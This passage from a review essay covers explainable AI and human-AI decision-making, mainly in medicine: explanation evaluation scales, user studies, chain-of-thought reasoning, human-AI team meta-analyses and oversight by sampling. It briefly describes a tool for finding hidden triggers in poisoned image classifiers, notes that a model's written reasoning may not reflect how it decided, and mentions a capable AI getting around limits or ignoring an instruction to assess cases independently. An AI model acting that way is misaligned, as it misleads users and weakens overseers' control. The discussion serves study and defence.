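Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey belonged to a twelfth team, which reviewed the psychology of explanation and advised on testing. They proposed measuring whether an explanation satisfied users, whether it gave them an accurate mental model of the system, whether they then did the task better, and whether they trusted the system only as much as they should. DARPA's test plan compared an ordinary system with an explainable one, and also ran the explainable one with its explanations switched off. Without that last condition, a team could have credited its explanations for an improvement that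 came from a more accurate system.

### Explaining as something the user does

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, argue that explaining is a process by which two parties reach common ground, and that no sentence or picture is an explanation in itself. Users still have to work out what a machine's output means by comparing cases, guessing at the machine's rule and looking for cases that break the guess. Mueller and colleagues call the usual alternative "spoon feeding": the developer's algorithm produces an explanation, the user receives it, and everyone assumes the user now understands.

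Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and displays a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected its answer. One way to make such a map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the answer changes. If the map highlights the upper left of the chest, the doctor may conclude that the program has found the collapse. But doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, which runs through the same area. If most of the collapsed lungs in the training images had already been treated, the program may have learned to detect tubes. The doctor can't tell from one map whether it has, but she could find out by checking the program's answers for patients who have a collapse but no tube. Those patients are also the ones who most need the diagnosis.

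Klein and Mueller drew up a scale for judging how far a machine's output supports this kind of reasoning, and Hoffman led its later development. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) sets out seven levels, which the table applies to the X-ray program:

| Level | What the system offers | What the doctor might get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What it responded to | The heat map |
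| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Several treated patients, all with tubes |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | An untreated collapse that it missed |
| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | A rule that gives a thin bright line more weight than the edge of the lung |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | A note that few untreated patients appeared in its training images |
| 6. Exploration | What would change its answer | A tool for erasing the tube, after which the program's score drops from 0.9 to 0.2 |
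| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way for user and system to correct each other | A way to mark the tube as irrelevant and retrain the program |

The first two levels could make the doctor more confident in a program that detects the wrong thing. At level 3 she has reason to be suspicious, and at level 6 she can test her suspicion.

Of the 34 systems that Hoffman's group scored, many offered only features, though others already let users explore. Five of the eleven systems from an early stage of DARPA's program scored no higher than level 1. The scores are fairly rough. The first two scorers initially agreed on only about half of them, and a system could reach level 6 even if the machine chose the "what if" cases and the user could not. The ranking also comes from theories of learning, and Hoffman's group left open whether people form better mental models, or trust a system more appropriately,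 at the higher levels.

Their other count is more damaging to the field, because only 11 of the 165 reports they found described an experiment with people. The 165 included reviews and opinion pieces, so the neglect was less extreme than those numbers suggest. But even if all 11 were among the 33 articles that presented a system's actual explanations, the other 22 had no such experiment. Sokol and colleagues similarly complain that the "support" in medical decision support mostly consists of justifying the machine's prediction.

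### Teaching people where a system fails

Asking users whether they understand a system is a poor test, because people overestimate how well they understand complicated things. More explanation can also make them feel surer without teaching them anything. Mueller and colleagues prefer to test users' mental models directly, for example by asking them to give reasons why the system might fail or to predict what it will do with a new case.

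The timing of explanations also matters. Mueller and colleagues cite Lamia Alam's work on a simulated diagnostic program, in which explanations affected people's trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the program was making mistakes or changing its diagnosis. A program that explains every answer may therefore use up its users' attention before they need it.

Mueller and Klein had argued since 2011 for tutorials that let people see a tool succeed and fail. In *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), Anne Linja, whose dissertation Mueller supervised, tested a version of this with Tesla's self-driving software. Linja gave people cards that each explained a rule about the car's behaviour, such as how it handles lanes, with examples and a description of when that behaviour changes. People then practised predicting the car's actions and learned at once whether they were right. The training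 improved their predictions.

Linja drew on problems that Tesla drivers had described on social media, so the method doesn't require access to the software's inner workings. But somebody has to collect the failures and revise the cards whenever an update changes how the car drives. Predicting what a car will do without driving it is also easier than taking the wheel in time, which the experiment did not test. So there is good evidence that the critics' own remedy improves people's mental models, but much less that it improves their decisions.

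### What DARPA's teams found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, about 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the program's last manager, lists lessons from the first round of evaluations. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases.

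The last finding is the most favourable to explainable AI, because it concerns the cases where people most need help. But Turek gives no figures for how much better people did, and the lessons date from 2019, halfway through the program.

One of Turek's examples shows why a good mental model is not enough. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a program that also looked for collapsed lungs. It explained each answer by showing other X-rays, which an algorithm had picked to teach the user why the program decided as it did. Radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could tell whether the lung had collapsed. But being able to predict the answer helps a patient only if the radiologist uses that knowledge to reject a wrong answer or accept a right one.

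### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

Experiments before 2025 mostly found that an AI's predictions made people more accurate and that explanations added little. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes work with specialists in online fraud and in matching papers to peer reviewers. Popular explanation methods did not improve performance in either task, although the methods' inventors had cited such uses as their motivation.

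In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident but no more accurate after seeing an AI's explanation. They answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw the explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. They had room to improve, since the researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The order of events may have hidden some benefit, because people had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds. Still, unwarranted confidence gives people less reason to ask for a second opinion.

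A developer can have a language model explain a prediction in a neutral or a persuasive tone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. A similar share of people outperformed it when they were also given a neutral explanation, but fewer did with a persuasive one. Although the analysis was exploratory, the result fits the critics' worry that an explanation can be convincing without being useful.

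Explanations can lower people's agreement with an AI as well as raise it. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people agreed less with an AI after seeing which features had most influenced its prediction. In the study's low-accuracy group, participants who saw how a different input would have changed the prediction agreed more, and their average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.48. An explanation should raise agreement when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, but an average across all cases can't show whether it did.

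*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason why results differ between tasks. It reanalyses two earlier experiments by estimating how much information about the right answer an explanation could add to what people's own judgments already reflected. If an explanation adds almost nothing, even an ideal reader could not decide better with it. That was roughly the case when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations barely helped them. Most readers already know that a word like "dreadful" signals a bad review. Few know which phrases signal a fake one, and when people had to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

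Before building anything, developers could have some people do the task without explanations, find out what those people miss, and choose explanations that supply it. Woods similarly wanted designers, in 1985, to find out why people diagnose badly before building a machine to help them.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. This resembles MYCIN's trace, but the trace accurately recorded which rules the program had used, while a language model's written steps may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. The steps are also fluent, which can make them convincing to readers even when one is missing.

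*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning a model gives for its verdict. Each of 800 people saw a photograph with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had put an error into some of the reasoning and left the rest sound. Participants first judged whether the reasoning contained an error, then said how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

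| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A step or premise left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some readers reported errors in sound reasoning, so the fairest comparison uses *d′*, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory. Readers' *d′* was about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details, but only about 0.75 for omissions. Omissions were also the most common kind of error when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. Models given the same checking task missed omissions too, so having a second model check the reasoning would not remove the weakness. Rule traces had the same limit, since they could not show what their builders had left out.

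Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, compared with neutral wording. If half the readers would have reported an error in neutral reasoning, about 38% would do so when the same reasoning sounded certain. The tone had almost no effect on agreement or trust, so a developer who surveyed only users' opinions would have missed the harm.

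The experiment provides less evidence about decisions. Nobody saw a verdict without reasoning, so the results can't show whether people would have judged better without the reasoning. People may also reasonably agree with a sound verdict even when the model's argument for it is bad. The moral questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, since readers could not look up the right answer. A missing step in a calculation might be easier to notice.

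Some people do read these steps closely. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interactive tool for diagnosing errors in models' reasoning. In its survey of nine experienced users, eight said they reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often, though this small, experienced group is a poor guide to how most people read it. The tool treats the written steps as material to investigate, much as Mueller and colleagues recommend.

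### Debugging, contesting and checking

Defenders of explainable AI can object that these experiments test only one use of explanations, and that developers also need explanations to find faults. Turek describes a tool for detecting poisoned image classifiers, into which an attacker has built a hidden trigger during training. Such a classifier might identify aircraft correctly until a small coloured patch appears in the picture. The tool alters images until the classifier changes its answer, and the user can guess from the alterations what the trigger looks like. The user then adds the suspected patch to other pictures and checks whether the classifier fails on them too. In September 2020, people using the tool did better than existing automated detection systems.

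This strongly supports using explanations as a debugging tool, and it also supports the critics' account of how explanations work. The user forms a hypothesis and tests it, which is level 6 on their scale. A developer can spend hours on this and run the classifier as often as necessary, but a doctor usually can't do either.

Explanation techniques sometimes improve a system's answers without showing the user an explanation. Another method that Turek describes checks whether a classifier is relying on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training, and corrects its answer if not. This raised accuracy on photographs of birds from 82.3% to 85.0%.

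People affected by a decision have a different interest in explanations, because they may want to contest the decision. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and prints that it would have approved the application if the applicant earned $45,000 instead of $30,000. If the applicant actually earns $48,000, she can get the record corrected. She benefits whether or not the explanation helped a loan officer decide, but only if it accurately describes how the program decided. An applicant who gets a plausible but false reason will contest the wrong thing.

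In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Edward Felten, who distinguished four complaints about algorithms: that they are secret, too complex to follow, unreasonable or unjust. A clearer account of how a program works addresses the complaint about complexity and may expose an unreasonable rule. But an applicant who understands the rule and thinks it unjust needs an argument that it is consistent with the law or with morality.

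The defenders' best argument about everyday decisions is that an explanation helps if it makes the answer quick to verify. In an invented example, an assistant that checks factual claims is right 90% of the time, and each error the user misses takes 30 minutes to fix. Accepting every answer therefore loses an average of three minutes per claim, so it isn't worth spending ten minutes researching each claim from scratch. If the assistant quotes the passage it relied on, the user can read it in one minute and catch, say, 80% of the errors, which saves an average of 2.4 minutes of fixing. A one-minute explanation that reveals only 5% of the errors saves nine seconds, so a sensible user will skip it.

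*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people decided under a time limit whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and others neither. The AI was right about some claims and wrong about others, and people reported whether they had based each decision on the verdict, the explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. This design can test whether an explanation leads people to use the correct verdicts and look further into the wrong ones. Fact-checking suits the defenders' argument because a short passage can settle many claims. A doctor who receives a recommended dose for a patient with sepsis has no such passage to read, and may not know whether the advice was good until the next day.

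## Whether the principles survive a more competent machine

A doctor who has no quick way to check a recommended dose can only compare it with her own judgment, and that comparison becomes less useful the further the machine outperforms her. When Woods criticised answer-giving programs in the 1980s, he assumed that the person and the machine had partial, overlapping expertise. His advice to combine diverse partners depends on that assumption, because one partner can catch the other's mistake only by being right when the other is wrong.

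Klein, Woods and their co-authors made a related assumption in 2004, when they set out ten challenges for machine teammates. They forecast that software agents might eventually join human teams in the way a young child or a novice can. Teammates would have to make allowances because such an agent would take language too literally, anticipate badly and miss nuances.

The forecast about coordination has partly held up. Language models are no longer especially literal-minded, but the programming agents were poor teammates, because they ignored each other's messages and failed to do what they had said they would. The comparison to a novice does not cover a machine that knows more about the job than the people in charge. Human teams give beginners little authority partly because beginners know less, and that reason no longer applies if a machine coordinates like a novice but diagnoses better than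 the specialist supervising it.

This has begun to happen in medicine. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* which found that OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Newer models have since replaced o1. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a clinical AI system called Doctorina with eight physicians, on about 30 primary care cases each. Doctorina put the correct diagnosis first more often than any of them, by margins of 7 to 47 percentage points. Woods's assumption could therefore fail slightly or badly, depending on the doctor.

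### Filtering a machine that is right 99% of the time

In the earlier filtering example, the user rejected half of the machine's wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, was right in 70% of the cases they took over, and slightly improved on a machine that was right 90% of the time. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the user behaves as before, the same formula gives an accuracy of

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.7) − (0.99 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.9638.

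The user and machine together are right in 96.4% of cases, compared with 99% for the machine alone. In 1,000 cases, the user corrects three or four of the machine's errors but introduces about 30 new ones. The user is as skilled as before, but now has only 10 errors to find among 1,000 answers.

This user could reject no more than about 1.2% of the correct answers without doing harm. Even someone who caught every error could reject only 2.4%. A user who kept rejecting 10% would have to be right in about 95% of the cases they took over, and few people that accurate need the machine. The filtering might still be worthwhile if the errors the user corrected were more than eight times as serious as the ones they introduced.

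A less accurate partner can still add something in principle. For yes-or-no questions, the signal detection model gives the best accuracy two independent sources can reach together. A machine that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time could reach about 99.1%, making one or two fewer errors per 1,000 than the machine would alone. But the person's opinion would have to count for very little in most cases, and people with the final say rarely give their own opinion so little weight.

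It looks more promising to have the user's rejection send the case to a second solver than to replace the machine's answer with the user's. If the second solver is right in 99% of the cases it receives, overall accuracy rises to 99.4%, even though the user still rejects 10% of the correct answers. The 99% figure is optimistic, because cases that one good solver gets wrong are often hard for another.

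### Experiments on people, machines and pairs

Real users may behave better than the one in this example, so the question needs experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

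People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The stronger partner therefore had the final say only when people were better at the task than the AI. The results do not show how pairs would perform if people advised and the AI decided. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to a team that ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the AI equally accurate on each. People improved on the AI when classifying birds, which they did well, but not when spotting fake hotel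 reviews, where they did little better than guessing.

The team's later work, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By October 2026 it included 420 papers, almost none in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the most extreme ones shrinks it to −0.20. Pairs that divided the work tended to do better, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

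Two trials in medicine used the same patient cases and scoring. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave physicians either GPT-4 or their usual resources. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that GPT-4 barely changed the physicians' scores, although it scored far higher alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) thought the way physicians and GPT-4 worked together might be at fault. They instructed GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the clinician's, list where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

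| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues; median scores) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a customised GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues; mean scores) | 75% | 87% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second |

The pairs in the last row performed so close to the AI alone that the gap could be chance. Everett and colleagues credit their design for this, which is plausible, though their clinicians also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

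They also found that the clinicians influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had entered them first, but only 3% when the AI had not seen them, although its instructions were to assess the case independently. An AI that repeats the clinician's ideas is less likely to catch the clinician's mistakes, so Woods's diverse partners can become redundant ones during a single consultation.

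Other reviews agree that adding a clinician to an AI does not reliably improve on the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, based that conclusion on studies that tested clinicians, AI and both together. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

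Many experiments compare doctors only with and without AI, and the gains are often large. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines unaided and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. They gained most on specialist cases outside their own field, where the rate doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. They made very few changes for the worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists with AI corrected an earlier mistake in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and lost accuracy in 0.6%.

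A doctor's skill still matters when the AI is good. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. If all the doctors had copied the AI, both groups would have ended with the same accuracy. The senior doctors probably kept more of their own correct answers, recognised more of the AI's good ones, or both.

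Another way to combine people and machines is to collect their answers separately and then pool them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Woods's assumption about overlapping expertise therefore still held for those cases. If a person paired with an AI does worse than the AI alone in other studies, the cause may be that one person has to decide whose answer to use.

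### Taking the person out of the decision

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. They expect it to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They think supervising doctors would often make its decisions worse. Highly trained people tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to correct it. The essay compares medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers.

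The argument extends Meehl's case for statistical prediction to taking histories, choosing tests and managing long-term treatment. Its most convincing example is narrow. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under standard care took more than 56. The AI had only one number to adjust, and blood sugar readings soon showed whether each change was correct. Requiring a doctor to approve every change would probably have mainly added delay.

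The comparisons on harder problems are less fair to the doctors. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally use for a baffling case.

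Nearly all the evidence also comes from written cases or simulated patients, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out. The blinded test of MYCIN had the same limit. In live use, information can get lost between the user and the model. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Chess is a poor guide to work that lacks its fixed rules, fully visible board and undisputed result.

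In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with an AI were not significantly less accurate than the AI alone. This weakens the claim that a supervising doctor reduces the accuracy of an AI that outperforms the doctor. Someone who favors removing the doctor can reply that the pairs were no more accurate either, and that the clinicians spent ten or eleven minutes on each case, which they could spend on other patients if their involvement adds nothing measurable.

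Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association, which holds that AI should only assist doctors, represents people whose jobs depend on whether AI does more than that.

### Keeping people for unusual cases, goals and values

A less drastic proposal is to give the machine the routine decisions and leave people the rest. Johnson and Vera observe that even with very sophisticated technology, people usually set the goals, watch for anomalies and take over when automation fails. They cite a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. This finding is a strong reason to keep pilots in today's cockpits, but it does not show how many of those situations a more capable machine could have handled.

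Handing unusual cases to people improves accuracy only if people do better on them than the machine does, even if the machine does worse on them than usual. In an invented example, a machine that is right in 990 of 1,000 medical cases marks 40 as doubtful and would get 34 of those right. A person who is right in 70% of the doubtful cases gets 28, so handing them over reduces the number of correct answers to 984. A person who can examine the patient and is right in 95% of them gets 38, which raises the number to 994.

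The machine must also identify the doubtful cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld its diagnosis when it was uncertain. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with its advice and 62% when it withheld doubtful advice. Withholding advice therefore prevented almost all of the loss in accuracy on these cases. But clinicians also missed more conditions, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

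A developer can build this division of work into the machine from the start. Everett and colleagues cite Wilder and others, who trained a program to detect breast cancer that had spread. Wilder's team trained it to be most accurate where pathologists are weakest, and to learn when to pass a case to a pathologist. This approach is close to the diverse design Woods recommended, but it requires retraining whenever the pathologists or the machine improve. It also leaves people with only the hardest cases and little routine practice, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

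People may also know more about a patient's circumstances. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* cites research in which clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than an AI's, and other work in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the doctors treating the patients. This advantage may not last, since the Microsoft system outperformed physicians while working within a testing budget and spending 19% less per case than they did.

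The argument from values does not depend on the machine's weaknesses. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, propose that people keep responsibility for goals, norms and decisions that depend on values, while AI searches for information and draws inferences. They offer no experiment. Suppose, for example, an AI correctly estimates that, among patients like the one being treated, one drug will cure 94% and damage the hearing of 5%, while another will cure 90% and leave hearing intact. A violinist may reasonably choose the second drug and a retired accountant the first. Better estimates would help both patients, but each would still have to decide how much their hearing matters to them.

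This is a reason to let the patient decide, but it does little to justify the doctor's authority, since an AI could explain the choice to her directly. She would still need to know that the second drug exists. If the AI assumes that a cure matters most and shows her only the first drug, it has made the value judgment for her. Observability therefore helps even a patient who could never check the estimates, because she can see which options the machine left out and what it was trying to achieve.

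### Keeping control at some cost in accuracy

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, goes further and holds that people must keep the final decision-making authority over AI, partly because somebody has to answer for the result. In the example of the machine that is right 99% of the time, however, the user's authority over every case adds 26 errors per 1,000. If the decisions concern patients, that is a lot of errors to accept in order to have someone to hold responsible. Final authority may not make the user truly responsible either. A doctor who has to approve answers she cannot judge is in the double bind that Woods described, and it would be fairer to hold the hospital or the developer responsible.

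A better reason for human control is that every copy of a program makes the same mistakes. A thousand doctors will make different errors, but if an update causes a program to mishandle one drug, it may do so in a thousand hospitals on the same day. The damage could be worse if the program is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Somebody has to be able to notice either problem and stop the program.

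A hospital could oversee a program without having a person rule on every case. It could let the program decide within limits and record what it did and why, then check a random sample of the decisions. If the program is normally wrong in 1% of cases, a check of 500 decisions should find about five errors. If the rate has risen to 3%, the check should find about 15, which would almost never happen by chance at the old rate. The hospital could then narrow the program's limits or switch it off. Checking only a sample loses no accuracy on ordinary cases, but it would probably miss a rare failure that affects one patient in 10,000.

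*AutoAnalysis* works roughly this way. AI agents searched for papers, screened more than 15,000 records, read the promising ones and extracted the results. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. An agent built on a different company's model also rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten, so a small audit gives only modest assurance. The checkers also need a way to tell which decisions were wrong, and if they are less able than the machine, they may have to wait for the outcomes.

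Reviewing every case is more thorough but saves less work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that interviews the patient without giving medical advice, then drafts notes and a message. A physician must accept, edit or reject the message before the patient sees it. The review took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text.

Current rules mostly assume that kind of review. According to epocrates, insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability law assume a human supervisor. Governments can change such rules, so they don't show that a clinician improves the decision. Under them, though, a hospital that removed the clinician today would leave it unclear who was responsible.

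### Whether a less able person can direct the machine

All these forms of control put someone in charge of a machine that is better at the work. People already direct human experts in this way. A patient who could not perform an operation can refuse it, ask what would happen without it or choose a less risky one. A client can tell a lawyer to settle a case without knowing the law. Patients and clients can direct experts because they know what they want, can understand the consequences in their own terms and can call a halt.

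They also depend on arrangements outside the conversation, such as licences, second opinions, professional reputations and courts. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems lack the track records, defined roles and accountability that help people interpret a human colleague's mistakes. A second AI can offer a second opinion, but it may have learned the same errors.

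Training users does not fully replace those arrangements. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. These physicians had both medical knowledge and AI training, so patients can hardly be expected to catch such errors more reliably.

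A less able person can therefore direct a better machine's goals and limits more safely than its methods. The violinist can tell an AI to protect her hearing. If she also tells it which organism to suspect, and it follows her suggestion, she may lose the benefit of its greater knowledge. The clinicians whose diagnoses reappeared in GPT-4's list unintentionally influenced the AI in this way. Christoffersen and Woods wanted machines that people could redirect, but a machine more competent than its user should also object when an instruction conflicts with the user's goal, and then let the user decide.

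Even good instructions work only if the machine follows them. A more capable machine may find more ways around a limit, and a person who understands less than the machine may not notice. That strengthens the case for having separate software enforce the most important limits.

### Answers that a computer can check

For some problems, people can check a machine's answer without understanding how the machine found it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. AI systems now write Lean proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Checking these proofs takes none of the ingenuity that went into finding them, just as anyone with a calculator can check a number's factors by multiplying them together.

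In terms of the filtering formula, the kernel rejects practically all wrong proofs and no correct, complete ones. A rejection does no harm, because nobody has to substitute a worse answer and the AI can try again. This makes even an unreliable machine useful. If each attempt has a one-in-50 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the kernel will identify the correct proof. A doctor who received 100 treatment plans, only one or two of them good, would be worse off than before.

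People still have to make sure that the AI has proved the right thing. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its sorting program always returns a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The company also needed to require that the list contain everything the user put in. Such mistakes can be subtle, and finding them takes an expert in the subject. But a theorem may take only a few lines to state and thousands to prove, so the expert has far less to read and does not have to match the skill of the machine that wrote the proof.

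Most decisions have no such check, often because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer is. The best treatment for a patient, for example, depends on how she weighs a cure against its side effects. A decision also rests on facts, and a program that checks logic can't tell whether the patient forgot to mention an allergy. The outcome comes late and shows only what happened under the chosen option. A patient's recovery or death doesn't show whether another treatment would have had the same result.

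Partial checks are more common. Software can test whether a dose exceeds the safe maximum, whether two drugs interact or whether a plane has enough fuel for a new route. These checks work however capable the machine is, but each catches only the errors it was built for. A dose check, for example, will pass a drug for the wrong disease if the amount is within the limit.

The closest thing to a mechanical check on MYCIN was a laboratory culture, which can identify the organism without relying on the program's reasoning. But a culture can take days, and bacterial meningitis can kill sooner, so doctors have to start treatment before the result arrives. Even a clear result identifies only the organism. The choice of drug still depends on the patient's allergies, her kidney function and the side effects she is willing to risk.
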